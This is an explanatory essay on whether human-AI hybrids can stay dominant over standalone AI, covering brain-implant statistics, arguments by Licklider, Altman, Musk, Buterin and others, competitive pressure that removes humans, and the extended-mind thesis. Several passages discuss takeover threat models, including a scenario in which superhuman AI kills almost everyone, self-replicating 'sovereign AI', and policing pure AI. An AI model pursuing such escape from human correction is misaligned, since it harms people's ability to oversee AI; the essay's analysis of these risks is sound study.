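# Enforcing the dominance of human-AI hybrids over standalone AI

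## What human-AI hybrids are, and why anyone would police pure AI

A human-AI hybrid is a system in which a human mind and an AI work as one unit and the human mind affects what the unit does. A lawyer who drafts contracts with a chatbot and decides which clauses to keep forms a hybrid with it. A person whose brain exchanged signals directly with a computer would also be part of a hybrid. Pure AI is an AI system that sets its course and acts without a human mind as a working part. People may have built it, and may own it and live off its earnings, but no human judgment enters its work while it runs. Many cases fall near the border, such as an AI whose owner types one instruction on Monday and reads the results on Friday.

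Interest in hybrids comes largely from the fear that AI will surpass the people who made it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2017 that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario", according to a news article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. In a 2026 TED talk covered by the same article, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix predicted that everyone in his audience would end up with a brain chip, because those who held out would struggle to compete with colleagues who had one. Silicon Valley calls the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one "the Merge", Vance writes in *The Merge*, a magazine profile of the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Some advocates mainly want people to stay relevant and keep their own work, wealth and influence. Others, including Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain,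 also see merging as a route to safety, since a system that includes a person might keep to human purposes.

Phoenix's prediction rests on the idea that people with AI in their heads outcompete people without it. But if the AI does most of the work, a rival may do better still by leaving the person out. Taking the AI part out of a hybrid and running it alone is called unbundling. Anyone who wants hybrids to stay dominant must either hope that unbundling brings no advantage or prevent it. An enforcement regime is the system of rules, monitoring, penalties and institutions meant to keep pure AI from displacing hybrids. The AI police are the bodies that carry it out, whether their officers are humans, hybrids or machines. A defector is any person, firm, state or AI that builds or runs pure AI against the rules.

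### Four ways of joining a person to an AI

Hybrids differ in how closely they couple brain and machine. The loosest and by far the most common form is a person using AI tools through a chat window or by directing software agents. The person sees or hears what the AI produces and responds by typing or speaking. They can reject an answer, ask again or change the goal, but they can also stop reading and let the software carry on. Nothing physical changes when they stop reading, although the human contribution (the difference the human part makes to the hybrid's decisions or results) may have dropped to zero.

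A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a speech implant that reads signals from a paralysed man's brain. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that drives the muscles of speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network uses the electrical activity to estimate the probability of each English speech sound every 80 milliseconds. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000.

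The AI in such an implant is a decoder that translates intention into action. An essay published by MIT's computing college, *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, compares it to repairing a broken wire between the two, and adds that it can't read private thoughts, which arise in other regions of the brain. Vance writes of AI "fused right into his brain" when describing the first Neuralink recipient, Noland Arbaugh, but this overstates the case, because Arbaugh's implant moves a cursor that he uses to work a computer. Such a decoder is also a poor candidate for unbundling, because without a brain it has nothing to translate. The AI worth unbundling is on the computer that the cursor controls, and anyone with a keyboard can use that too.

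An exocortex is a proposed external computing system coupled so closely to a brain that it works as an extension of it. A person would remember and reason partly with it, rather than consult it like a chatbot. Nobody has built one. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, prefers additions of this general kind to replacing parts of the brain, arguing that the skull limits a replacement's capacity while an addition can keep growing.

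The closest coupling would join an AI with an uploaded mind, meaning a person's mind running as software, on the same hardware. This is hypothetical too, but it matters to the argument because an uploaded mind could run faster on a faster machine and its owner could copy it, neither of which is possible with a biological brain.

### Implants in late 2026

Implants are the only form of direct coupling that exists, and very few people have them. China has the most. About 120 patients there have had an implant for over a month, according to Hong Bo, chief scientist of the Lingang Laboratory, in *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026) from the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper). The company StairMed accounts for 42 long-term implants, which have electrodes inside the brain tissue. Beinao-1, a Beijing device whose electrodes sit outside the brain's protective membrane, accounts for more than 40. On 13 March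 2026, another Chinese device, NEO, became the first invasive interface anywhere to be approved for commercial sale. Surgeons had implanted it commercially 14 times by 5 December, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*.

Neuralink reports more than 30 participants. Seven of them had their operations in London in late 2025, as the hospital confirms in NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the kind regulators use to decide whether a device can be sold. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* stresses that the device remains investigational and that permission for the trial is not approval of the implant. The American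 company Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading a stent with 16 electrodes through a blood vessel to a spot beside the motor cortex. It had implanted 10 patients by November 2025. 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026) repeats that figure but warns that such counts carry different dates. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* also lists Science Corporation, Paradromics, Precision Neuroscience and Blackrock Neurotech as companies in the field.

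The Chinese, Neuralink and Synchron counts total about 160 people. Including the smaller trials, probably about 200 people are living with an implant. Historical totals depend on the criteria used. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites one review that found 67 participants in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and another that used wider criteria and found 214 patients. These numbers exclude the ordinary brain stimulators that treat Parkinson's disease and headsets worn outside the skull, which Yicai Global reports are used by at least several hundred thousand people in China.

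Engineers measure cursor speed in bits per second, which rewards both quick and accurate selection. According to Neuralink figures relayed in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), an able-bodied person with a mouse reaches 8 to 10 bits per second, and several implant users have exceeded that range. Some participants type at 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Published research reports lower speeds for both tasks. The man in the study by Card and colleagues controlled a cursor at 2.9 bits per second, and two paralysed participants in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* typed at up to 22 words a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%.

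Speech is faster. The man Card and colleagues studied used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researcher present. He kept a full-time job and averaged 56 words a minute. Neuralink puts conversational speed at 140 words a minute. At the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit of information per letter of English, 56 words a minute is about five bits per second, in the same range as the cursor results. A home internet connection carries tens of millions of bits per second. Paradromics' *Think Fast* advertises more than 200 bits per second, but that is a benchmark of the company's device, not a rate at which a patient has communicated.

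Implants are cruder at sending information into the brain than at reading it out, and none delivers a sentence, let alone an idea. Xing and colleagues describe five people who received electrical stimulation of the cortex over periods of two to ten years, which gave them sensations of touch. Neuralink plans an implant for blind people that would at first produce images resembling early Atari graphics.

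These are medical devices used by patients. NEO, which doctors prescribe, controls a glove that helps people with spinal cord injuries grasp things. The MIT essay groups implanted interfaces with pacemakers and cochlear implants rather than with consumer gadgets. The operation carries risks that make sense for someone who cannot move or speak. In BrainGate, a long-running American research programme, 14 participants had 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious, over 12,203 days of follow-up, according to Xing and colleagues. A healthy person would be taking the same risks for a link that is, at best, about as good as using a mouse by hand.

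Some companies want to avoid surgery. *'The pieces are finally in place'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the inventor has joined Subsense, whose system involves snorting nanoparticles. If either approach worked well, healthy people might buy it. For now, any hybrids competing with pure AI are people using AI tools.

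### The problem in five steps

The case for policing pure AI runs as follows.

1. A hybrid contains a capable AI.
2. The human part is slower than the AI, and nobody can copy it.
3. Someone can run the AI part alone.
4. The AI running alone wins enough contests for money, territory or security that hybrids lose their position.
5. So hybrids stay dominant only if someone prevents step 3, or if step 4 is false.

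Suppose two shipping firms license the same AI to route their vessels. One has a manager approve every change of course, which takes two minutes each time. The other lets the AI act at once. The first firm earns more and keeps its manager if the manager often catches expensive mistakes. But if the manager almost never changes anything, the second firm is faster and cheaper, and the first must drop the approvals or lose customers. Competition would then remove people from shipping without anyone intending it. To prevent this, an enforcement regime would have to forbid firms from letting AI change course without human approval, detect when they did, and impose a loss large enough to outweigh the gain, in every port where a ship could register.

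Step 1 is hardly controversial for people who use AI tools. Each of the other four has its critics.

How much a human slows down a hybrid depends on how often the human has to act. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the limit. If a person takes up a fraction *h* of the time a task originally requires, speeding up the rest can make the whole task at most 1/*h* times faster. If the person accounts for a tenth of the original time, the hybrid can never become more than ten times faster, a limit that the AI alone doesn't have. If the person makes only one decision a month, the limit is so high that it may never matter.

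Kitamura also derives a ceiling, but with a different argument. In that model the brain has a fixed processing capacity, Φ<sub>H</sub>, while an attached machine can add as much capacity as engineers build. Kitamura assumes that any processing that settles whether a decision has the person's genuine consent must happen in the brain, and that the brain cannot exchange information with the machine faster than Φ<sub>H</sub> allows. This limits how much the person can authentically decide, however large the machine grows. Kitamura also assumes that AI capability grows exponentially, so it eventually passes that limit, and from then on brain-machine interfaces alone cannot keep up. The result follows from these assumptions and is not based on measurements. Someone who thinks a person can genuinely consent to a general policy and leave the details to a machine will reject the premise about consent.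 To raise the limit, Kitamura proposes enlarging the brain with lab-grown neural tissue, at some risk to the person's sense of identity. Uploading would be another way around the brain's fixed capacity, since software can be copied.

Whether someone can run the AI part alone depends on how the hybrid is built. It is easy when the AI is a general-purpose model on a server. It would be harder if the AI needed signals from a living brain to function, as today's speech decoders do, though a competitor could always build a different AI that did not need them. In a deep enough merger, there might be no separate AI part to remove.

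Whether pure AI would win depends partly on how much people still add to AI, and experiments and workplace records give conflicting evidence about that. It also depends on law and politics, because people who own the machines, hold the votes and write the rules might keep their position even if AI outperformed them at every skill. These advantages would protect them less in conflicts over territory and security, because a state that loses a war may be unable to keep its laws.

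Some people who accept all the earlier steps still object to the conclusion in step 5. It assumes that hybrids should be dominant, but someone who expects pure AI to look after human interests sees no need for that. It also assumes that prevention is possible, but no police force may be capable of it, or it may require a force so powerful that the force itself is dangerous.

These disputes raise five questions. Do hybrids lose to pure AI? Can anyone tell the two apart, when the person in a supposed hybrid may change nothing the AI does? Can an enforcement regime find and stop pure AI wherever it runs? How long would it have to keep doing so? And is enforcement worthwhile, given that a power able to suppress pure AI everywhere might by itself provide much of the safety that people hoped to get from merging?

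## What advocates and critics of merging have argued

Arguments for joining people to computers go back at least to 1960, when *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a partnership that it treated as temporary. Licklider hoped that brains and machines would come to depend on each other like the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without a certain insect, and the insect, which cannot eat without the tree. People would set the goals, ask the questions and judge the results, while machines would search, calculate and plot.

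Licklider, a psychologist, recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time preparing to think. He spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious once he saw them. This is a sample of one, as he acknowledged, but it gives an idea of the possible gain. By Amdahl's law, a machine that did all that preparation instantly would have made him at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times faster. Any further gain would have required speeding up Licklider's own thinking or removing him from the process.

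Licklider was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", but he expected a "fairly long interim" first, in which the partnership between people and computers would do the best work. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much militarily significant thinking before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He said people would set the goals "at least in the early years", which left open whether they would continue to do so.

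Licklider also described a decayed form of partnership, found in some large computer systems of the 1950s, in which the remaining operators mainly did what engineers had failed to automate. He refused to call these systems symbiotic and suggested the name "humanly extended machines". A hybrid gradually becomes one when its human part keeps only the jobs that nobody has automated yet. Licklider did not propose holding the machines back to prolong the interim.

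### How long enhanced people could keep pace

Two enthusiasts for machine intelligence, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, doubted that merging would keep people competitive for long. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, reports their views. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks.) Moravec argued that the human mind evolved in surroundings very unlike a digital world, so an uploaded mind would have to become radically non-human to compete with AIs there. Kurzweil favours connecting brains directly to computers, but he expects such links to keep pace with AI for only a couple more decades. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis thought the biological part of a hybrid would become too small to matter.

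Moravec's argument is a bigger problem than Kurzweil's for anyone who wants hybrids to stay dominant, because uploading is otherwise the best answer to the slowness of the brain. However fast it ran, an upload would still have habits of mind shaped by life in a body, and removing them to keep up with standalone AI would also remove much of what the merger was supposed to preserve. Kurzweil's couple of decades is a forecast that depends on how fast each side improves.

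Sotala and Yampolskiy think that enhancement may buy time and may help people control unsafe AI for a while. They include merging among the five proposals they consider most promising in the medium term, along with regulation, confining AIs, building AIs that only answer questions, and giving AIs deliberate weaknesses in their motivation. Their long-term list omits merging and consists of teaching AIs human values and building them with human-like minds. So they support merging as a temporary measure alongside regulation.

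### Altman and Musk

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Sam Altman gives the reasoning behind his remark that merging is probably the best case. He argues that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict, so it is better for everyone to be on one team. The alternative he describes is for humanity to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands control to the main system.) Altman defines merging broadly enough to include both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot. By that definition, he thinks the merge has already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel.

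The argument about conflict works only if the merger leaves no pure AI outside the team, and Altman gives no reason to expect that. He holds that people will build superhuman AI unless they destroy themselves first, and friendship with a chatbot doesn't stop its maker from running the same model without a human partner. He ends the post by calling for worldwide coordination but doesn't say what governments should coordinate on. In his 2025 post *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman is more relaxed. He predicts that "at least some people" will choose to "plug in" and that the merge will happen slowly.

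In talks and interviews since 2016, Elon Musk has argued for implants on the grounds of bandwidth. He says that anyone with a phone is already partly a machine, that typing with thumbs is a slow way to get information out of a brain, and that a fast implant would let people go along with AI instead of falling behind it. But even an implant much faster than today's would only reduce the time a person spends typing and reading, and deciding would take as long as before.

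Other critics object to merging even if it succeeds. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that the merger Altman considers a good outcome would be another form of human extinction, because the merged beings would no longer be human.

Some advocates favor merging because they dislike the alternative. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that limiting AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. It predicts that people will "roll the dice" instead, and so expresses hope for a faster fusion of man and machine. Vitalik Buterin has developed this line of thought furthest.

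### Buterin's proposal and the tension in it

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, arrives at merging after rejecting two other plans for living with superintelligent AI. Under one, a single international body would build the AI and become, in effect, a minimal world government. Buterin objects that people don't trust any institution with so much power. He ran nine small online polls asking whether respondents would prefer one group to monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year lead, or everyone to wait ten years. A majority chose the delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them. The respondents were people who happened to see his posts, so the polls are weak evidence about the public.

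The other plan is to have many AIs of similar strength keep one another in check. Buterin doubts that such a balance would last, based on his experience with Ethereum. Its community cut the share of the network running one dominant program from above 70% to under 45%, but only through deliberate effort, and a self-improving AI might pull ahead before anyone could respond. He also argues that even a stable balance among AIs would leave people as their pets.

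Buterin's third option is merging, which would start with tools that keep the user involved, such as an image editor in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a draft. Brain-computer interfaces would come next, cutting the time for a person and a machine to exchange information from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps might include biological improvements to the brain and, eventually, uploading. Buterin also argues that people who give feedback at each step of a decision have less reason to leave the high-level planning to the AI, which makes the AI less likely to do something badly wrong on its own.

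The early steps are uncontroversial, but Buterin goes further because he doubts that a ban on superintelligent AI could be enforced. He argues that without a world government able to find and stop every small group "hacking on individual GPUs with laptops", someone will eventually build a superintelligent AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people. (GPUs are the chips that run most AI.) He thinks people using tools with their hands could not compete with it. Since he opposes such a government, he wants people to become able to keep up with the AI.

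But those small groups would still exist after the merger, and nothing in the proposal prevents one of them from unbundling a hybrid or building a pure AI from scratch. If pure AI then outperformed hybrids, the hybrids would lose their dominance unless someone stopped every such group, which would require the same world government. Buterin's plan therefore avoids the need for AI police only if hybrids can match pure AI.

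Elsewhere in the essay he gives a reason to doubt that they can. Many science fiction stories, including *Star Trek*, show superintelligent computers taking orders from ordinary humans. Buterin finds this unstable, because under any competition "the civilizations where humans take a back seat would outperform" those where humans insist on control. He is writing about people without enhancements, and an enhanced person would be less of a handicap. Still, his reason is that the human is less intelligent and less informed than the machine, and a faster connection removes only part of that difference. If an AI thinks a thousand times faster than a person, waiting one second for human thought is like a person waiting about 17 minutes. Uploading might close the gap, but then Moravec's argument applies.

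### Wiblin's bird and Buterin's answer

Rob Wiblin put this problem to Buterin in a 2024 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Buterin had just said that, in a world with any competition left, whoever handed their decisions entirely to the bots would win. Wiblin argued that the same reasoning applied to hybrids. An engineer building the fastest possible machine to fly from New York to London, he said, would not design it around a live bird, which would only slow it down. Similarly, the business and geopolitical pressures that force people to adopt AI would then force them to drop the human. The question therefore became "can you ban the pure AGI" and insist on hybrids at all times, which struck him as "a heavy lift".

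Wiblin also thought merging would come too late, because dangerous AGI might arrive within five or ten years and good brain-computer interfaces would probably take longer. Two years later, no implant gives a healthy person an advantage, so his objection has held up well.

Buterin gave two reasons why intelligence might differ from flight. The first is that flight is easy to specify, whereas success in the world often depends on politics. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's theory that human intelligence evolved mainly through political games of deception and counter-deception, which would make people well adapted to complicated social settings. The second is that AI developers already build on human material, since they train their systems on terabytes of text and video made by humans.

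The point about training shows that pure AI has human origins, not that a hybrid needs a living person, because a model trained on human writing keeps what it has learned when it runs without one. The point about politics does concern a living person. If people remain better than AI at judging and persuading other people, unbundling would lose that advantage. The advantage would last only until AI learned the same skills, and it would matter less as AIs did more of the negotiating with each other.

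Buterin himself then asked what competition would do even if he was right in the short term. He brought up Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which imagines an economy of uploads who multiply until they have nothing to spare. In such a world, Buterin feared, the only minds able to pay for their own computing might be those that had become less and less conscious. He called this "a real fear" and didn't say whether he would ban pure AI. Elsewhere in the interview, he suggested that a large implant industry might become a political ally against AI that is separate from humans.

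They also disagreed about whether losing would be so bad. Wiblin had enjoyed being a child in the care of adults he didn't understand, and could imagine enjoying something similar under benevolent AIs. Buterin cited people with tens of millions of dollars who keep working as evidence that many people want to shape the world as well as live comfortably in it. They agreed that it would be worth finding out what most people prefer.

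### Buterin's statements of 2025 and 2026

Buterin has continued to favour AI that works with people. In a post reported by Bitcoinist, he contrasted AI done wrong, which creates independent, self-replicating intelligent life, with AI done right, which provides "mecha suits for the human mind" (mechas are giant robots with a human pilot inside). According to BlockTempo, he also suggested in the post that human judgment could be "distilled", for example with prediction markets that learn to imitate a slow and expensive human process cheaply. This would make a hybrid faster, because people would have to judge only occasionally, but it would also reduce their part in it.

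In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) proposes a different way for people to survive alongside pure AI. He is replying to a well-known scenario in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone by 2030. He prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". His examples include air filters, sensors that detect new viruses, software without exploitable bugs, and personal AIs that protect their users from manipulation. If such defences worked, hybrids could tolerate some pure AI without anyone needing to search every laptop for it.

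This would ease but not remove the tension in the 2023 proposal. Defences against attack don't stop a competitor from doing the same work for less, so hybrids could be safe and still lose their position. Buterin also accepts that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead. Against a superintelligent persuader, he would give each person an analyser that is only slightly less superintelligent. If pure AI is much better than hybrids, the analyser will probably have to be pure AI too.

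Buterin also still supports enforcement. In the same essay he backs a treaty on the most advanced hardware and insists that it cover military projects. According to Bitcoinist, he has also described a global "soft pause" on industrial-scale computing to gain time in an emergency. These measures would restrict large data centres, but not the small groups with laptops that made him turn to merging.

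Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted much of the reply but not its general preference for armour. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that armour is better when there is a choice, but argues that often there isn't one. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, for example, because putting everyone in body armour isn't feasible. He thinks superintelligence is similar in that the most powerful AIs at any time must be trustworthy, and he wants international coordination to govern how AGI is developed.

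In February 2026 Buterin published an update of his views on AI and Ethereum. According to Erdscribe, its two main aims are to keep people free and empowered and to make sure that the world doesn't blow up. HODL FM reports that most of the post is about practical near-term work, and that human-AI integration is among the more radical long-term possibilities. Buterin has also criticised a developer who announced an AI that earned its own money and replicated without a human. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports that he warned against lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs, because a system that people correct less often has more chance to pursue the wrong goal.

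Buterin (2026), in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, calls for AI that is a "bicycle for the mind" rather than a car in which the passenger goes to sleep. He concedes that this kind of AI is "fundamentally harder to scale" than full automation, but thinks most people would find it more agreeable. Both may be true, in which case the outcome depends on who chooses, since voters might prefer this kind of AI while investors and customers pay for full automation.

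### Why hybrids might not lose

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen, whose view Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise, argues that a stand-alone computer is very unlikely to become superintelligent, because a society of many minds always outmatches an individual one. He expects superintelligence to come from improving the "global brain", the collective intelligence of everyone on Earth. On this view, an AI cut off from people has lost most of what made it capable. But a network of minds doesn't have to include humans, since copies of an AI can also divide up a problem and correct one another's mistakes. Heylighen's argument therefore applies more to a solitary AI than to a large population of AIs.

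Blay Whitby, a philosopher of AI who also appears in the survey, expects computers to augment people, not replace them. He notes that the most intelligent people have not consistently acquired the most authority, which is a good reason not to assume that a cleverer AI would automatically end up in charge. This is less reassuring about competition between organisations, because a company doesn't have to put its AI in charge to take business from a rival that waits for human approval.

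Licklider had a more practical reason for keeping people involved, which was that they could handle situations so improbable that no one had programmed the machine for them. He pointed out that the combined probability of such situations is often too large to ignore. A person who does nothing for a year and then prevents a disaster may well have been worth employing. This argument is somewhat weaker than it was in 1960, because modern AI doesn't stop and wait for new instructions whenever something unexpected happens. It now applies only where a person still handles surprises better than the AI does.

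### The selection argument

The critics' main argument is that competition removes any part that slows a system down, as it removed the manager in the shipping example. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe this process in ordinary employment. Once a machine can do a task about as well as a person, it may cost less than the person's salary, and it often works faster, for longer and with fewer errors. The tasks that machines can't yet do then make up a growing share of the economy, which increases the reward for automating them. Similarly, as the AI part of a hybrid improves, the hybrid loses relatively more by waiting for the human part.

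Including a human has drawbacks besides delay. Buterin observes that a starship under full computer control could do without large hallways, artificial gravity and climate control. Similarly, a company that drops its human decision-makers can save on the offices, reports and meetings that keep them informed.

Selection removes people with a handicap only where competition is too tight for them to survive with it. The extreme case is Hanson's world of uploads living at subsistence. A hybrid with a small handicap and a large fortune could survive for a very long time.

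The same pressure could act within a single person. Someone with an exocortex could replace a slow part of their thinking with a faster module, and would have a reason to do it again each time a competitor did. After enough upgrades, the hybrid would be pure AI, even though nobody had ever run its AI part alone.

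## Does merging erase the line between hybrid and pure AI?

Someone who had replaced their thinking with AI modules, one at a time, might deny that they had become pure AI. They could argue that each module became part of them when they installed it, so the resulting faster mind is their own. On this view, after a full merger there is no separate AI that could outcompete the hybrid.

The best philosophical support for this is *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which argues that a mind can include things outside the body. One of its examples is Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 300. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player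 whose brain implant turns shapes as fast as the button does. They argue that if the implant's work counts as thinking, the button's should too, because the only difference is that one happens inside the skull and the other outside it.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example concerns two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was available in her memory. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he looked it up, since the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had mistakenly written "51st Street", he would have walked there instead,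 even though nothing inside his head would have been different.

They list four features that make Otto's case convincing:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds.
4. He consciously accepted it at some time in the past.

They are unsure whether the fourth condition is necessary. None of the conditions requires a fast connection, and they describe a woman who still knows where the museum is even though her memory is poorly linked to the rest of her brain. By the first three conditions, an AI that someone consults about everything and never doubts could already be part of that person's mind, even without an implant. The fourth would exclude any conclusion the AI had only just reached.

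The third condition is a problem for anyone who wants people to matter in a hybrid, because a machine can be most fully part of a person's mind when the person contributes least. For example, a manager who approves whatever the AI proposes meets the condition perfectly but adds nothing to the decisions.

Clark and Chalmers also point out that removing the external part makes the whole system worse at its task, just as losing part of the brain would. Whether an AI could compete with its owner depends instead on what happens when the person is removed. Otto's notebook does nothing without Otto, but a capable AI may do as well or better without its owner. Something can also be part of a person's mind and still compete with them. A waiter at a favourite restaurant could go into business against a regular customer even if, as Clark and Chalmers suggest, the waiter might hold some of the customer's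 beliefs about what the customer likes to eat.

### McConaghy's growing machine

The technology entrepreneur Trent McConaghy applies a similar idea to AI in the slide deck *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The slides show the silicon part of a hybrid catching up with the brain and then far outgrowing it, with the reassurance "it's all still you!" Two slides later, only the silicon part remains.

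McConaghy explains the steps in a 2024 episode of the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)*. The machine part would start with perhaps a tenth of the brain's power. The brain would correct it constantly, much as developers train chatbots on human feedback, but for one person and in real time. As the connection improved, the machine would match the brain's power and eventually reach a thousand times that. When the person was dying at 90, they would discard the brain like a fingernail clipping and continue in silicon.

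He expects constant correction to work until the machine is as powerful as the brain, or perhaps up to five times as powerful. Beyond that, he doesn't know whether the intelligence in the machine would feel like the same person or more like their child. He also expects the machine to insist that it is the person whether or not this is true, so asking it wouldn't settle the question.

The last step is unbundling, although McConaghy presents it as survival. If the machine can carry on without the brain on the day the person dies, it could probably have done so the day before. A competitor with a copy could have dropped the brain decades earlier and saved the time spent waiting for the brain. Chalmers (2014) likewise writes in *Mind Uploading* that to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems, we "will probably have to ...", either by replacing it bit by bit or by scanning it into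 a computer.

### How little of the hybrid would be human

Hugo de Garis foresees the same growth but draws the opposite conclusion. His book *The Artilect War* predicts a war over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence. He claims that a grain of sugar has trillions of times the potential computing capacity of a human brain. If a mother added such a grain to her baby's brain, only about a trillionth of the child's capacity would go to human thoughts. In his view, she would in effect have killed her baby and be left with an "artilect in human disguise".

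In a conference paper with the same title, de Garis estimates that the brain processes about 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second, based on a hundred billion neurons with ten thousand connections each, and each connection signalling up to ten times a second. His figure for a handheld artilect is 10<sup>40</sup>, which assumes that the machine stores one bit on each atom. He expected this by about 2020, but no commercial computer comes close to it.

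His argument also holds with much smaller numbers. Suppose a brain stays at one unit of processing power while the machinery attached to it starts at one unit and doubles every year. After *n* years, the brain's share of the total is 1/(1 + 2<sup>*n*</sup>). That share falls from a half to 3% after five years, just under 0.1% after ten, and about a trillionth after 40. Starting with a smaller machine only delays this decline. To grow from a tenth of a brain to a thousand brains, McConaghy's machine has to double a little over 13 times. At one doubling a year, someone who received it at 30 would reach that point at about 43.

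But a part that does little of the computation can still have a large influence on the result. Suppose an AI narrows a million possible plans down to eight, and a person picks one. Singling out one plan from a million takes about 20 bits, because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. The AI supplies 17 of those bits and the person supplies three, or 15%. The person's share stays the same even if the AI uses a thousand times more computation to compare the plans. If the person also starts by saying what sort of outcome they want, and this rules out all but one in a thousand plans, they supply 13 of the 20 bits.

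This calculation assumes that the AI can't predict what the person will choose. If it can, asking adds no information, and a competitor who skips the question gets the same plan sooner. If the person can't tell the plans apart, their choice is unpredictable but no more useful than a coin toss. De Garis is right that a competitor would lose almost no computing power by leaving out the brain. They would lose something else only if the person gives the machine a direction it could not have worked out for itself.

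Kitamura's model of brain enhancement assumes that the risk to a person's sense of self grows with the amount of added brain tissue but is zero for an attached computer of any size. De Garis rejects the assumption about computers.

### Machines built like brains

De Garis's baby has a brain and an alien machine side by side. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, instead propose an exocortex that would work the same way as the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They argue that most of the cortex runs variations of a single algorithm. When experimenters rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes to the hearing area of young animals' brains, that area learned to process vision. Adults can also learn to see, to a limited extent, through a device that presses patterns on the tongue. An artificial region that followed the same algorithm might therefore function as another part of the cortex.

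Sotala and Valpola rely on a theory of attention in which regions of the cortex constantly compete over what to represent, and each pushes its neighbours towards an interpretation that matches its own. With enough connections between them, the brain and the exocortex would settle on the same object of attention and form a single mind, as the brain's two hemispheres do. Each would first have to learn what the other's signals meant, which would probably take months or years. The person might then move into the exocortex without noticing, because memories already move from one part of the brain to another. As the brain aged and failed, the exocortex would take over its functions until the person existed only in the exocortex.

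Sotala and Yampolskiy think that someone enhanced in this way might stay roughly human and keep their original values, but that attaching programs very unlike a brain could change how the brain itself works. If so, de Garis's percentages matter less than how closely the machinery resembles a brain, since a hybrid could be 99.9% artificial and still think like a person.

Nobody is close to building such a device. Between 200 and 250 million nerve fibres link the brain's hemispheres, and Sotala and Valpola estimate that joining two minds would take at least millions of connections, but the speech implant that Card and colleagues tested has only 256 electrodes. A commenter on the forum post *We have to Upgrade* also doubts that implants can greatly enhance adults, because much of the variation in human ability arises while the brain is first developing. Sotala and Valpola argue, however, that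 adult brains adapt surprisingly well to slow changes, and that engineers could keep adding fresh, ready-to-learn areas to the exocortex.

A successful exocortex would also make unbundling easier. *Research direction*, a self-described highly speculative forum post, suggests uploading someone gradually by training a neural network to predict their brain's activity and write activity into the brain. Once the network could predict the brain well enough to stand in for it, the hybrid would no longer need the brain, and neither would anyone who had copied the network. This kind of exocortex would probably also be at a competitive disadvantage, because its builders have to use the brain's algorithms, while builders of a standalone AI can use any that work.

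Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* considers what might happen to people who don't accept that restriction. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise it, people might hand over many of their skills to external modules that are not conscious, and so stop experiencing anything. The modules would be so useful that people who adopted them could outcompete uploaded minds that refused them.

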